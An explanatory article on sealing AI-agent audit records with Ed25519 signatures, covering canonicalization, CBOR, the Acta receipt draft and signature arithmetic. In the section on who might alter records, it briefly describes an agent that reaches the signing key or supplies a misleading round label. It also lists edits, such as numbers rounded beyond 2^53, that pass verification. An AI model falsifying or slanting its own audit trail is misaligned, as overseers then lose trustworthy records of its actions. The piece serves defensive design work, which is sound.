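# How a digital signature seals an audit record so that altering one byte makes verification fail

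## What a sealed record is and what it promises

An audit record is a log entry that states an action, who or what took it, and when. Organisations keep these records to reconstruct events, spot intrusions and hold people to account. A sealed audit record also carries a digital signature, a short value that software computes from the record's bytes and a secret number. Anyone with the matching public number can check the signature against the record, and the check fails if the signed bytes have changed.

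Software that runs AI agents (programs in which a language model picks actions and carries them out through tools such as a payment service) now writes records of this kind. This one will serve as the example throughout:

```
{"agent":"a7","amount":100,"t":"2026-12-01T09:00:00Z","tool":"pay"}
```

Agent a7 used a payment tool at 09:00 UTC on 1 December 2026 and paid 100. The record is written in JSON, a common way of writing named values as text, and takes up 67 bytes in ASCII, which uses one byte for each letter, digit and punctuation mark. Suppose someone changes the payment to 900 by overwriting the 24th byte, which holds the digit 1, with a 9. In ASCII, 1 is 00110001 and 9 is 00111001, so the edit flips one bit out of 536. The file is the same length and still valid JSON, and nothing about it looks wrong.

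Cryptographers worked on this problem long before there were AI agents to log. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee wrote a technical report on it in 1997. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, credit them with first defining the requirement that an intruder who steals today's key should still be unable to insert, change, delete or reorder yesterday's entries in an audit log unnoticed. In January 1998 Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, described a method that takes little computation and protects logs on a computer that an attacker might take over. They published a journal version, *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, in 1999. They had in mind electronic wallets, door-entry systems, digital cameras and "mobile computing agents" running under a hostile host. More recently, *Notarized Agents* (2026) lists several projects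 from 2024 to 2026 that issue signed "receipts" for the actions of AI agents. Farley describes one of them in *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (2026), an Internet-Draft, which is a working document and not a standard. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), on audit trails for agents that use tools, cites Bellare and Yee's report.

### Hashes, keys and signatures

A hash function is a public procedure that turns a byte string of any length into a short, fixed-length value called the digest. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, returns 256 bits whether the input is the 67-byte record or a feature film. The same input always gives the same digest, and the procedure uses no secret. Hash functions are useful for security because nobody can find two different inputs with the same digest using any realistic amount of computing. Such pairs must exist, since there are far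 more possible inputs than digests. For practical purposes, though, the record with 100 and the record with 900 have different digests.

A signature scheme starts with a key pair. Software picks a secret random number, the signing key, and computes the public key from it. Working out the signing key from the public key would take more computing power than anyone has. In Ed25519, the scheme used for most of the agent receipts that *Notarized Agents* describes, each key is 32 bytes long and a signature is 64 bytes.

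The signing procedure takes the signing key and a byte string called the signing input, and returns the signature. The checking procedure takes the public key, a byte string and a signature, and returns accept or reject. Many systems first rewrite a record into one fixed form, a step called canonicalization, so the signing input can differ from the bytes in the file. For now, the signing input is the 67 bytes above. A digital signature depends on every byte of the signing input, so the checking procedure will reject a signature copied from a different record. A handwritten signature is easier to reuse because it looks much the same on every page.

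The verifier is the person or program that runs the check. It needs no secret and, once it has the public key, no network connection. Farley makes it a design aim that an auditor should be able to check a receipt without asking its issuer for anything.

Shared-key codes are an older and faster way to seal a record than digital signatures. HMAC (hash-based message authentication code) feeds a secret key and the record's bytes through a hash function and returns a tag. The verifier recomputes the tag from the same key and the received bytes, then compares the two. Changing one byte gives a different tag, so against someone who lacks the key, HMAC detects tampering as well as a signature does. But an auditor who has the key to check the tag on a record of 100 can also make a valid tag for one of 900. If the operator and the auditor later disagree about the amount, the tag cannot settle the dispute,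 because either of them could have made it.

Schneier and Kelsey had to design around this because their log entries carried shared-key tags. In their scheme, an outside reviewer receives keys to decrypt the entries they may read, but not the keys that make the tags. To find out whether the log is genuine, the reviewer sends the log's latest values to a trusted server, which holds the secret and checks them. Ma and Tsudik object that the server must be reachable for every check and becomes a single point of failure. They also treat a dishonest verifier who holds secrets as an attacker, and a more dangerous one than an outsider. Public-key signatures give the verifier no secret to misuse, so they suit records that a customer, a regulator or an opponent in court may want to check.

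### Checksum, hash and signature compared

Plenty of software already stores a check value next to its data. What a signature adds depends on whether a change to the data is an accident or a forgery, and on whether a forger can overwrite the check value too.

| Value beside the record | One-byte accident | Edit by someone who also replaces the value | Who can make a matching value |
|---|---|---|---|
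| CRC-32 checksum | Always caught | Missed | Anyone |
| SHA-256 digest | Caught, except with negligible probability | Missed | Anyone |
| HMAC tag | Caught, except with negligible probability | Caught, unless the editor has the shared key | Everyone able to check it |
| Signature | Caught, except with negligible probability | Caught, unless the editor has the signing key | Only the holder of the signing key |

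CRC-32 is a 32-bit checksum that networks and file formats use to detect accidental damage. The calculation treats the record's bits as the coefficients of a polynomial, divides it by a fixed polynomial G of degree 32 using arithmetic modulo 2, and keeps the remainder. Damage goes undetected only if the difference between the old and new bits, also treated as a polynomial, is a multiple of G. A difference confined to one byte has the form x^k · e(x), where k gives the byte's position and e(x) has degree 7 at most. G has a constant term of 1 and so shares no factor with x^k. G would therefore have to divide e(x), which is impossible because e(x) is nonzero and has a lower degree than G. CRC-32 therefore detects all 67 × 255 = 17,085 ways to change exactly one byte of the example record.

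A CRC-32 checksum always detects a change to a single byte, whereas a signature is only overwhelmingly likely to detect it. But the checksum doesn't protect against forgery, because computing it requires no secret. Someone who changes 100 to 900 can run the same public calculation on the new bytes and overwrite the old checksum. A forger who can't overwrite the checksum can still make the altered file match it if they can freely set four consecutive bytes elsewhere in the file.

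A SHA-256 digest prevents that second trick because nobody knows how to construct a different record that matches an existing digest. It does not prevent the first, in which the forger computes a new digest for the altered record and replaces the old one. A digest alone protects a record only if it is stored where the forger cannot change it. The same gap appears in real agent logs. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes an open-source package by Brian Kuan that writes each agent action as one line of a file and includes in every line a hash of the line before. Anyone can check such a file without a key, but because the hashes require no key, whoever holds the file can also delete a day's entries, recompute the hashes and end up with a consistent log.

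A forger who edits a signed record can still recompute every public quantity, but also needs the signing key to produce a signature that fits the version with 900. The seal therefore makes it possible to detect deliberate changes by someone who does not have the key. In Microsoft's *Securing AI Agents with Cryptographic Receipts*, a lesson for beginners, learners sign a receipt for an imaginary travel agent's flight search, change one byte in one field and run the check again, and it fails. The exercise leaves the old signature in place, so it does not test a forger who attaches a new one. The argument for that case has to come from the mathematics of the scheme.

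### Who might alter the record

Almost every claim about a seal depends on who the attacker is, especially whether they can use the signing key.

The easiest adversary to deal with is an outsider with access to storage, such as a thief with a database password or an employee of the company that hosts the backups. Signatures work well against this person, who can read, edit, copy and delete records but cannot sign them. They protect less if the intruder takes over the machine that does the signing. Schneier and Kelsey write that no security measure can protect entries written after the takeover, because the machine will log whatever the attacker wants. Entries from before the takeover can still be protected with keys that change as the log grows.

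The log's operator, the company that runs the agent and keeps its records, is a harder case. It may have reason to change a recorded payment of 900 to 100, and it commonly holds the signing key. In Agent Receipts, an open specification by Otto Jongerius, the agent platform signs the records, and *Notarized Agents* points out that this puts the key on the operator's side. A product from the company Attested Intelligence signs through a proxy that the operator also controls. An operator with this control can edit a record and sign it again, and the new version passes verification.

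Yet Farley cites dishonest operators as a reason to have signed receipts, because the operator of an ordinary central log can silently alter or omit entries. A signature made with the operator's own key does not restrain the operator while it holds the only copy of the record, but it does once a customer also has a copy. If the customer's signed record shows a payment of 100, the operator can still produce a signed record for 900, but it cannot recall the customer's copy or plausibly deny having signed it, and the two validly signed, conflicting records of one payment are themselves evidence.

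The agent usually acts through a harness, the software that calls tools on its behalf and writes the log. If the harness keeps the key and the log out of the agent's reach, the agent has less power over old records than a storage thief. Attested Intelligence does this and gives the agent no keys. If the agent can run commands on the machine where the harness keeps its key, it can do whatever the operator can. An agent with no access to the key or the log still has some influence over what gets recorded. For example, Farley's format includes an optional label, supplied by the agent, that groups actions into rounds of work. He warns that a malicious agent could supply a misleading label, which the signature would then preserve.

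### The promise, stated exactly

Let m be the signing input and pk the public key. Let m′ be any byte string that differs from m, even by one bit, and that the signing key has never signed. The promise is that nobody without the signing key can produce a signature that the check accepts for m′ under pk, except with negligible probability. With that same exception, the check fails whether someone changes a 1 to a 9 in the signing input and keeps the original signature, or also tries to construct a new one.

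In theory, a "negligible" probability is one that shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial as the keys get longer. Ed25519 keys come in only one size, so in practice the word refers to an estimate that the best known attacks with ordinary computers need about 2^128 operations. A billion machines, each doing a billion operations a second, would take about ten trillion years.

The promise holds only if several conditions are met. The signature scheme, including any hash function inside it, must be as hard to break as cryptographers believe, a conjecture that is well tested but unproven. The signing key must have stayed secret. The verifier must get the signer's real public key from a source the forger does not control, and must rebuild exactly the signing input that the signer used. The promise also covers only records the signer has never signed. If a7 made a genuine payment of 900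 the day before, someone could substitute that record and its signature for this one, and the check would pass because the signer did sign the substitute.

Even when all of this holds, the seal can only reveal a change, and only if somebody runs the check. Anyone who can write to the file can still change the 100. Schneier and Kelsey say that their own scheme detects manipulation after the fact but does not prevent it, and that preventing deletion takes hardware that cannot erase, such as a write-once disk or a paper printout. They mention that Cliff Stoll attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

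The seal does not repair a damaged record either. A rejection does not show which byte changed, what the byte used to be, or whether the cause was fraud or a failing disk. If exactly one byte is wrong, a verifier could search for the original by trying 17,085 candidates, of which only the true record should pass. With two wrong bytes there are about 144 million candidates, and the number keeps growing rapidly with each additional wrong byte. Under Farley's rules a verifier must reject a receipt that fails the check, so a person who cannot forge a record for 900 can still spoil the record for 100 by changing any byte. The auditor will know that something happened to the record, but will need an intact copy to learn what a7 paid.

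## Which bytes the signature covers

The example so far has used the 67 bytes of the stored file as the signing input. Few audit systems can rely on those bytes staying the same, because ordinary software routinely rewrites JSON. A database may reorder the members of a record, and a log viewer may add line breaks to make long entries readable. These changes alter the bytes but not the data, so a signature over the original file fails even though nobody has tampered with the record.

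Canonicalization lets a signature verify even when two copies of a record encode the same content in different bytes. The signer and the verifier each apply the same fixed rules to their copy, and the signature covers the resulting bytes. The rules must turn identical content into identical bytes, or verification will reject valid copies. They must also produce different bytes whenever the content differs, or someone could swap one record for another and the old signature would still verify.

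### One record, many spellings

The same JSON content can be written as many different sequences of bytes. *The I-JSON Message Format* (Bray, 2015), which defines a stricter profile of JSON for use between internet systems, states that the order of an object's members does not affect its meaning. The four members of the example record can therefore appear in 24 orders. Any number of spaces, tabs and line breaks can appear between the parts. A character in a string can be written as itself or as an escape (`\u` followed by four hexadecimal digits), so `"pay"` and `"p\u0061y"` are the same string. The number 100 can also be written as `100.0`, `1e2` or `1.0E2`. The record has 41 characters inside its strings, so order and escapes alone allow at least 24 × 2^41, or about 53 trillion, files with identical content.

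JSON Web Signature, a widely used standard, keeps the bytes fixed by converting the data into base64url, an encoding that uses only letters, digits and two punctuation marks, and signing the resulting text. Nothing then needs reordering or respacing, but a person opening the log sees encoded text instead of a readable record. *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, leaves the record as readable JSON and canonicalizes a copy of it for signing. The specification, RFC 8785, is informational and outside the standards track of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that develops most internet standards. Farley's receipts and Microsoft's lesson both use JCS.

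JCS borrows most of its rules from the way JavaScript writes values. Suppose a program has stored the example record like this, in 85 bytes:

```
{ "tool": "p\u0061y", "t": "2026-12-01T09:00:00Z",
  "amount": 1.0e2, "agent": "a7" }
```

1. The software parses the text into data. The escape `\u0061` becomes the letter a, and `1.0e2` becomes the number 100. The spaces and the line break between the parts are not data, so they disappear.

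2. It writes each value back in the single spelling that JCS allows. Strings keep their characters as they are, except for quotation marks, backslashes and control characters, which have fixed escapes. Numbers take the form that JavaScript would print. The result has no whitespace between its parts:

```
{"tool":"pay","t":"2026-12-01T09:00:00Z","amount":100,"agent":"a7"}
```

3. It sorts the members by name. The name `agent` comes before `amount` because g comes before m, and `t` comes before `tool` because a shorter name precedes a longer one that begins with it.

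4. It encodes the text in UTF-8, which for these characters gives the same bytes as ASCII:

```
{"agent":"a7","amount":100,"t":"2026-12-01T09:00:00Z","tool":"pay"}
```

These are the 67 bytes of the original record, so a signature made over them fits both files.

If a record contains nested objects, the software sorts their members too. It keeps list elements in their original order, because that order carries meaning. Names outside ASCII need more care because JCS sorts by UTF-16 code units, the 16-bit values in which JavaScript and Java store text. Rundgren and colleagues supply test data in which a grinning-face emoji sorts before a Hebrew letter. A program that sorts by UTF-8 bytes reverses the two, so every correct verifier will reject its signature on that data.

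JCS recognises only the equivalences that JSON itself defines. It leaves Unicode text unchanged, so an é stored as one character and an é stored as an e plus a combining accent give different signing inputs, even though they look the same on a screen. Some parsers also convert the string `2019-01-28T07:45:10Z` into a date object and write it back as `2019-01-28T07:45:10.000Z`. Both strings name the same second, but verification fails even though nobody altered the record. Rundgren and colleagues therefore require software to keep such values as strings and convert them in a separate step.

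### The same record in CBOR

CBOR (Concise Binary Object Representation) is a binary format that holds much the same kinds of data as JSON in fewer bytes. It allows more than one encoding of the same value. In hexadecimal, the shortest encoding of 100 is `18 64`, where the first byte signals that a one-byte number follows. A writer can also store 100 as a two-byte number, `19 00 64`, or pad it to four or eight bytes. According to RFC Editor's *RFC 8949 CBOR* (2020), an application that doesn't need deterministic encoding should also accept the longer forms.

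Deterministic CBOR gives each record a single encoding. According to the IETF draft *CBOR CDE* (2024), which builds on RFC 8949, the core rules generally require the preferred serialization, which for an integer is the shortest one. They also require every string, list and map to have its length at the start, and a map's members to be sorted by the bytes of their encoded names. In CBOR the first byte of a short name contains its length, so the example's members are ordered `t`, `tool`, `agent`, `amount`. The whole record takes 51 bytes, whereas JCS produced a different order and 67 bytes. A signature over one form does not verify against the other, so a receipt format has to specify which canonical form it uses.

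Specifying "deterministic CBOR" does not settle how to sort the names in a map. According to the source code of the CBOR library *cbor2* (Docs.rs), RFC 8949 defines two ways to sort them, either by their bytes or by length first and then by bytes. Both give the same order for the example record, but they differ for a map whose names are the numbers 100 (`18 64`) and −1 (`20`). Sorting by bytes puts 100 first because 18 is less than 20, while sorting by length puts −1 first because its encoding is shorter. (The comment in the library's code gives these two results the wrong way round.) In *CBOR Common Deterministic Encoding (CDE)*, a later version of the IETF draft, Bormann (2025) says that the original rules leave some decisions to each application, which makes it harder to offer deterministic encoding as a standard option in CBOR software.

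### The Acta receipt

Farley's draft defines a format called the Acta receipt, which shows how a real system specifies which bytes to sign. Farley works for ScopeBlind, whose software issues these receipts, and he submitted the draft as an individual. The IETF lists no publication stream for the draft, which means no IETF group has taken it up. The current version, 03, is dated 29 August 2026 and expires on 2 March 2027 unless he renews it. Microsoft's lesson describes the draft as "currently in the standards process". This overstates its position, because Farley asks only for informational status.

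An Acta receipt for a7's payment could look like this:

```
{
  "payload": {
    "type": "protectmcp:decision",
    "tool_name": "pay",
    "decision": "allow",
    "issued_at": "2026-12-01T09:00:00Z",
    "issuer_id": "sb:issuer:4Kpm7Q3wXx2b"
  },
  "signature": {
    "alg": "EdDSA",
    "kid": "sb:issuer:4Kpm7Q3wXx2b",
    "sig": "(128 hexadecimal digits)"
  }
}
```

The payload records that a policy check allowed the use of the payment tool. In the signature object, `alg` names the signature algorithm (Ed25519 belongs to the EdDSA family), `kid` identifies the key and `sig` holds the signature. The signing input is JCS(payload), the payload put through the four steps above:

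```
{"decision":"allow","issued_at":"2026-12-01T09:00:00Z","issuer_id":"sb:issuer:4Kpm7Q3wXx2b","tool_name":"pay","type":"protectmcp:decision"}
```

The issuer's software signs these 139 bytes, writes the 64-byte signature as 128 lower-case hexadecimal digits and attaches the signature object to the original receipt. It does not transmit the canonical bytes, so the verifier canonicalizes the received payload again and checks the signature against the result.

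Farley calls this arrangement the envelope shape. Some systems still use an older, flat shape, which has no `payload` member. Its fields sit at the top level beside a `signature` member that contains only the hexadecimal string. To obtain the signing input, software removes the `signature` member and canonicalizes the rest. It must remove the member entirely, because setting it to null would add bytes that the signer never signed.

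A verifier must first determine whether a receipt is flat or an envelope. If it applies the flat rule to the envelope above, it removes the signature object and canonicalizes the rest, which is the payload wrapped in `{"payload":` and a closing brace. That string is 151 bytes long, but the issuer signed only the 139-byte payload, so verification fails on a valid receipt.

The envelope's signing input contains neither `alg` nor `kid`. Farley leaves them out because verification fails anyway if someone changes them. The verifier uses `kid` to look up the public key in a source outside the receipt, so a false identifier leads to the wrong key or to none, and a false `alg` leads to the wrong procedure. He still forbids verifiers to treat either value as attested by the issuer. His reasoning assumes that no two identifiers lead to the same key. If an issuer publishes one key under both an old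 name and a new one, someone could swap the names in `kid` and the signature would still verify. The draft also requires the signed `issuer_id` to match `kid`, so a verifier that compares the two will notice the switch. Flat receipts don't have this gap because the signature covers their algorithm and key identifier as ordinary members.

### Edits that leave the signature valid

For a given public key, the result of a check depends only on the signing input that the verifier rebuilds from the file and the signature bytes that it decodes from the file. An edit that changes neither will pass. The claim that a seal detects any altered byte therefore applies to the signing input, not to every byte of the stored file.

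Whitespace is the simplest case. The compact 67-byte record has 17 parts (braces, names, colons, values and commas), with 18 places before, between or after them where a space, a tab or either of two line-break characters can go. These 72 one-byte insertions leave the signing input unchanged, but none of the 17,085 one-byte replacements counted earlier does. The 85-byte version already contains spaces and an exponent, so 34 one-byte replacements in it go undetected: 33 swap one whitespace character for another, and one changes the e in `1.0e2` to a capital. A space inside a string is data, though, so changing `"pay"` to `"pay "` makes the check fail.

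These edits don't change what the record states, so a canonicalizing system deliberately ignores them. Someone who needs to show that a file itself is untouched, such as a forensic examiner who has copied a disk, should also keep a digest of the file's exact bytes.

The text of the signature can also vary. Farley requires lower-case hexadecimal, but *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings* (Josefsson, 2006) defines hexadecimal as case-insensitive, so a decoder that follows it reads `c5af` and `C5AF` as the same two bytes. On average, 48 of a signature's 128 digits are letters, and each can be upper or lower case, so such a decoder accepts about 2^48 spellings of a typical signature.

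Base64 has a less obvious version of the same problem. Each character carries 6 bits. An Ed25519 signature is 64 bytes, or 512 bits, so the first 85 characters hold 510 bits, and the 86th holds the last 2 and has 4 bits to spare. Josefsson requires encoders to set the spare bits to zero but lets decoders choose whether to reject other values. IETF's *Base-N Encodings* (2025), a draft replacement for his specification, keeps that rule. Four spare bits can take 16 values, so a lenient decoder accepts 16 encodings of every signature. If the 86th character should be A, for example, any letter from B to P decodes to the same 64 bytes.

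Microsoft's lesson stores each signature as 86 characters of unpadded base64url and decodes it with a standard Python function that, by default, ignores the spare bits in the last character. Someone could therefore alter that character in a receipt's signature and the lesson's check would still return true.

The payload stays intact in all these cases, so the altered spelling matters mainly to software that uses the signature's text for something besides verification. If an accounting program detects duplicates by comparing signature strings, a second spelling can make one payment look like two. Josefsson warns that an attacker can similarly defeat a string comparison by hiding characters that a decoder ignores. In Acta logs, the next receipt contains a digest of the previous one, including its signature text, so a respelled signature would break that link even though the signature itself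 still verifies. Software can prevent these problems by decoding the signature, encoding it again under the strict rules and rejecting it if the text differs.

### Numbers too large to tell apart

Large numbers are a more serious exception, because an edit can change a record's content and still pass verification. JavaScript and many JSON parsers store every number as an IEEE 754 double, a 64-bit format that keeps 53 significant binary digits. A double can hold every whole number up to 2^53, which is 9007199254740992, but the next one, 9007199254740993, needs 54 digits. It lies exactly halfway between the two nearest doubles, 9007199254740992 and 9007199254740994, and the usual rounding rule picks the one whose last stored binary digit is zero, which is 9007199254740992.

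| Text in the file | Number after parsing | Text in the signing input |
|---|---|---|
| `"amount":9007199254740992` | 9007199254740992 | `"amount":9007199254740992` |
| `"amount":9007199254740993` | 9007199254740992 | `"amount":9007199254740992` |

Changing the final 2 to a 3 flips a single bit in the file. The record now contains a different amount, but the signing input stays the same, so the old signature still passes. A ledger program that parses whole numbers exactly will read the false amount from a record that the verifier has accepted.

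The specifications rule out such numbers. Rundgren and colleagues require every number in the data to fit a double, and the second amount in the table does not. Bray warns that a sender cannot expect a receiver to treat any integer beyond 9007199254740991 as exact. However, most parsers round without reporting an error, so the original digits are gone before the canonicalizer receives the number. To enforce the limit, a verifier must check the digits in the text before the parser converts them.

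Rundgren (2018), in *RFC Errata*, proposed raising Bray's limit by one, to 2^53, but his report is still marked "Reported", meaning nobody has confirmed it. A double can store 2^53 exactly, but a program that reads 2^53 (9007199254740992) after parsing cannot determine whether the file contained that number or the one above it, so Bray's lower limit is safer for signed records. The JCS specification, which Rundgren co-wrote, also recommends the lower limit for whole numbers.

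Many databases give accounts and transactions 64-bit identifiers, which can reach this range, though a payment in cents would have to exceed 90 trillion dollars to do so. Between 2^62 and 2^63, neighbouring doubles are 1,024 apart, so roughly a thousand consecutive account numbers share one canonical form. An intruder could replace the payee's account number in a signed record with another that has the same canonical form, and the signature would still verify. Long decimals lose digits in the same way. In an example from Rundgren and colleagues, 333333333.33333329 becomes 333333333.3333333.

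The remedy in both specifications is to write such numbers as strings. In `"amount":"9007199254740993"`, each digit is a character in the signing input, so changing any digit changes the signed bytes. The receiving program has to know that the string represents a number, and the format should allow only one spelling of each number, because `"055"` and `"55"` are now different data. Acta's receipt type for spending gives the amount as a JSON number, with 99.50 as its example. JCS writes that as 99.5, which is harmless, but a large enough amount would be subject to the rounding problem.

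CBOR can encode integers up to 2^64 − 1 exactly, so the two amounts in the table have different encodings. That difference is lost if a program loads the amounts as doubles before encoding them. The CBOR standard warns that JavaScript can silently lose precision when it decodes integers of more than 53 bits.

### Data that the record holds only as a digest

The Acta receipt above does not include the amount a7 paid. The amount is an argument of the payment tool, and Farley forbids issuers to put raw prompts or tool arguments in the payload, to protect privacy. His format instead offers an optional `payload_digest`, which contains the associated data's SHA-256 digest and length in bytes. If the arguments are `{"amount":100}`, the receipt can carry their digest as 64 hexadecimal digits and their length as 14. The signature covers the digest, and the digest commits the issuer to the arguments.

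Verifying the signature does not check the stored arguments. If someone changes a stored argument from 100 to 900, the receipt's signature still verifies, because the signing input contains a digest of the arguments rather than the arguments themselves. An auditor can detect the change only by hashing the stored arguments and comparing the result with the digest in the receipt. If nobody kept the arguments, the auditor can confirm that the issuer signed the 64-digit digest but usually can't learn what arguments it represents.

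The comparison also depends on hashing the right bytes. In Microsoft's lesson, the code canonicalizes a tool's arguments with JCS before hashing them, so an auditor can start from any equivalent JSON text. Farley's definition of `payload_digest` does not prescribe a canonical form, so an auditor should keep the exact bytes. He is much stricter about `policy_digest`, which commits the issuer to the policy files that governed a decision. Software must hash each file separately and then hash a sorted list of the file names and digests. If it joined the files instead, files containing `ab` and `c` would produce the same bytes as files containing `a` and `bc`, and an operator could pass off one set of policies as the other.

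Hashing hides data only if nobody can guess it. Microsoft tells learners that replacing the raw arguments with a digest keeps the content private, but the digest in the lesson's own example, a flight search from SYD to LAX, gives very little privacy. There are 26³ = 17,576 possible three-letter codes, and so about 309 million ordered pairs. A computer testing ten million pairs a second could try them all in about half a minute and find the match. The amount in a7's payment would be even easier to find. `payload_digest` is exposed to the same attack, and it can also include a preview of the data's first 256 characters. For arguments as short as `{"amount":100}`, the preview would show the whole text, which is hard to reconcile with Farley's ban on raw arguments.

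To defend against such guessing, software adds a random value called a salt to the data before hashing. An attacker testing the guess "100" must then also guess the salt, and a random 16-byte salt has 2^128 possible values. The issuer must keep the salt out of the receipt, because anyone who had it could resume guessing. A password database can store its salts beside the hashes, because those salts are meant to stop an attacker from testing one guess against many accounts at once.

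Farley uses salts in an optional extension called commitment mode. For each protected field, software builds a small JSON object and canonicalizes it:

```
{"name":"amount","salt":"(random value in base64url)","value":100}
```

For each field, the issuer places a zero byte in front of the name, value and salt and computes the SHA-256 digest. It then combines the digests of all the fields by further hashing into one value, `committed_fields_root`, which goes into the payload, so the signature covers it. To reveal a field such as the amount later, the issuer hands over its name, value and salt, along with the few other digests the verifier needs to recompute the root. Including the name prevents someone from presenting one field's digest as another's. Each field has its own salt of at least 16 bytes, and Farley recommends 32. If two fields shared a salt, revealing one would give away the salt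 and expose the other to guessing.

Salts also let an organisation that must erase a customer's data do so by destroying the values and their salts, after which the digests in the receipt no longer help anyone recover the values. The signature remains valid because its signing input has not changed. However, auditors can no longer check those values, so a company that needs the arguments as evidence has to preserve them and their salts for as long as a dispute might arise.

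### Signing the bytes or signing their digest

Two systems can agree on the canonical form and still sign different bytes. Farley requires software to give the canonical bytes directly to the signature algorithm. For the receipt above, Ed25519 receives all 139 bytes. The code in Microsoft's lesson first computes the SHA-256 digest of the canonical bytes and gives Ed25519 only the 32-byte result:

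- Acta: signature = Sign(signing key, JCS(payload))
- Microsoft's lesson: signature = Sign(signing key, SHA-256(JCS(payload)))

Either method detects a changed payload, though hashing first also assumes that nobody can find two payloads with the same SHA-256 digest. But the two methods are incompatible. An Acta verifier checks the signature against the 139-byte payload, so it rejects a signature made over the 32-byte digest. The lesson's verifier checks against the digest, so it rejects Acta signatures. Ed25519 already hashes its input internally, and hashing first does not replace that step. Farley explicitly prohibits the extra hash.

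Version 01 of Farley's draft, published on 25 April 2026, helps to explain the confusion because it contradicted itself. One passage described signing the SHA-256 digest, while the instructions for signing and verifying used the canonical bytes. After a reader, Sam Gardner, pointed this out, Farley corrected the passage in version 02 on 28 June. The sample receipt in Microsoft's lesson has the same date as version 01, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the lesson's code follows the passage Farley later corrected.

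According to the lesson, its format follows Farley's draft, but the two differ in more than the hash. The lesson's receipts keep their fields at the top level, as in Acta's flat shape, and attach a signature object, as in Acta's envelope, so they match neither shape. The signatures are in base64url, where Acta uses hexadecimal, and the signature object includes the public key, which raises separate questions about trust. To make an Acta verifier accept these receipts, a developer would have to rearrange the fields and sign them again. Re-encoding the existing signatures would not be enough, because they cover different bytes.

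An auditor could mistake a mismatch over the extra hash for tampering, because a rejection does not show its cause. Farley's draft comes with test cases that give the expected canonical bytes and signature for a sample receipt, so developers can test a new verifier before relying on it. If a verifier rejects every receipt from one issuer, including receipts fresh from the signing software, the auditor should first check that the signer and verifier use the same signing input.

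## How signing works and why one changed byte fails

Once the signer and the verifier agree on the signing input, signing and verification are arithmetic on its bytes. Ed25519 turns those bytes into a large number, the challenge, and the signature contains the solution to an equation that includes the challenge. A different record gives a different challenge, so the old solution no longer satisfies the equation. *Edwards-Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (EdDSA)* (Josefsson and Liusvaara, 2017) describes the procedure, a variant of an older signature scheme by the cryptographer Claus Schnorr. Below, M stands for the signing input, which for a7's payment is the 67-byte record.

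### Adding points on a curve

Ed25519 calculates with points. A point is a pair of whole numbers (x, y), each between 0 and p − 1, where p is the prime 2^255 − 19. The pair must satisfy

−x² + y² = 1 + d·x²·y² (mod p)

where d is a fixed constant and "mod p" means that only the remainder after division by p counts. Any two points add up to a third:

- x₃ = (x₁y₂ + x₂y₁) / (1 + d·x₁x₂y₁y₂)
- y₃ = (y₁y₂ + x₁x₂) / (1 − d·x₁x₂y₁y₂)

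Dividing by a number modulo p means multiplying by its inverse, the number that multiplies with it to give 1 modulo p. The denominators are never zero, so the formulas work for every pair of points. The point (0, 1) acts as zero, because adding it to another point leaves that point unchanged.

The specification fixes a starting point B, the same for every user, and nB means B added to itself n times. Repeated doubling makes nB fast to compute even when n is enormous. For example, 100B = 64B + 32B + 4B, which takes six doublings and two additions, and a 255-bit n takes 254 doublings and at most as many additions. Nobody knows a comparably fast way to recover n from nB, which is called the discrete logarithm problem. The estimate of 2^128 operations for breaking Ed25519 is based on the best known attacks on this problem.

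The multiples of B repeat in the same order after LB = (0, 1), where L is the prime 2^252 + 27742317777372353535851937790883648493. Two multiples of B are therefore equal exactly when their multipliers leave the same remainder when divided by L.

### Making the keys and signing the record

To create a key pair, the software generates 32 random bytes as the signing key and hashes them with SHA-512, a relative of SHA-256 that produces a 64-byte digest. The two halves of the digest have different uses.

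1. The software clears the three lowest bits of the first half, clears the highest bit and sets the second highest. It reads the result as a number s, which is always a multiple of 8 between 2^254 and 2^255.
2. It computes the public key A = sB. A fits into 32 bytes, because 255 bits hold y and one more bit shows which of two possible values x has.
3. It keeps the second half of the digest, the prefix, as a further secret for use in signing.

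Signing then takes four steps. The sign ‖ joins byte strings end to end.

1. r = SHA-512(prefix ‖ M) mod L
2. R = rB
3. k = SHA-512(R ‖ A ‖ M) mod L
4. S = (r + k·s) mod L

The signature consists of R and S, at 32 bytes each. The number k is the challenge, and r is a one-time secret, or nonce. This is where the record and the key enter:

| Value | Depends on the record | Who can compute it |
|---|---|---|
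| s, the secret number | No | Signer |
| A, the public key | No | Signer, who publishes it |
| r, the nonce | Yes | Signer |
| R, first half of the signature | Yes | Signer, who publishes it |
| k, the challenge | Yes | Anyone with the record, R and A |
| S, second half of the signature | Yes | Signer, who publishes it |

Josefsson and Liusvaara publish test data against which developers can check their software. In one test the message is a single byte, 72 in hexadecimal, which is the letter r in ASCII. The signature, with R on the first line and S on the second, is:

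```
92a009a9f0d4cab8720e820b5f642540a2b27b5416503f8fb3762223ebdb69da
085ac1e43e15996e458f3613d0f11d8c387b2eaeb4302aeeb00d291612bb0c00
```

The signature has the same length for one byte as for a7's 67.

The signer has to read the record twice, because the hash in step 3 includes R, which depends on the hash in step 1. This is no problem for 67 bytes but can be awkward for a very large file. For large files, Josefsson and Liusvaara define a variant, Ed25519ph, which signs the SHA-512 digest of the message and adds a fixed label to the hashes in steps 1 and 3 to distinguish it from plain Ed25519. Their test data include two signatures made with one key, a plain Ed25519 signature of the digest of "abc" and an Ed25519ph signature of "abc" itself. The signatures begin `dc2a4459` and `98a70222` respectively, even though both calculations work on the same 64 bytes. The extra hash in Microsoft's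 lesson uses SHA-256 and adds no label, so it is not Ed25519ph.

### Checking the signature

The verifier has the record, the signature and the public key A, but neither s nor r. It recomputes k from R, A and the record it received, and tests whether

SB = R + kA

If the record is unchanged, the two sides of the equation are equal. S has the same remainder modulo L as r + ks, so SB = rB + k(sB) = R + kA. The signer needed s to produce S, but anyone can check the equation because it contains s only inside the point A.

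Josefsson and Liusvaara give the full check with both sides of the equation multiplied by 8, and add that checking the shorter equation, without the 8, is sufficient. Both checks give the same result for an honestly made key and signature, but they can give different results for signatures made with maliciously constructed keys.

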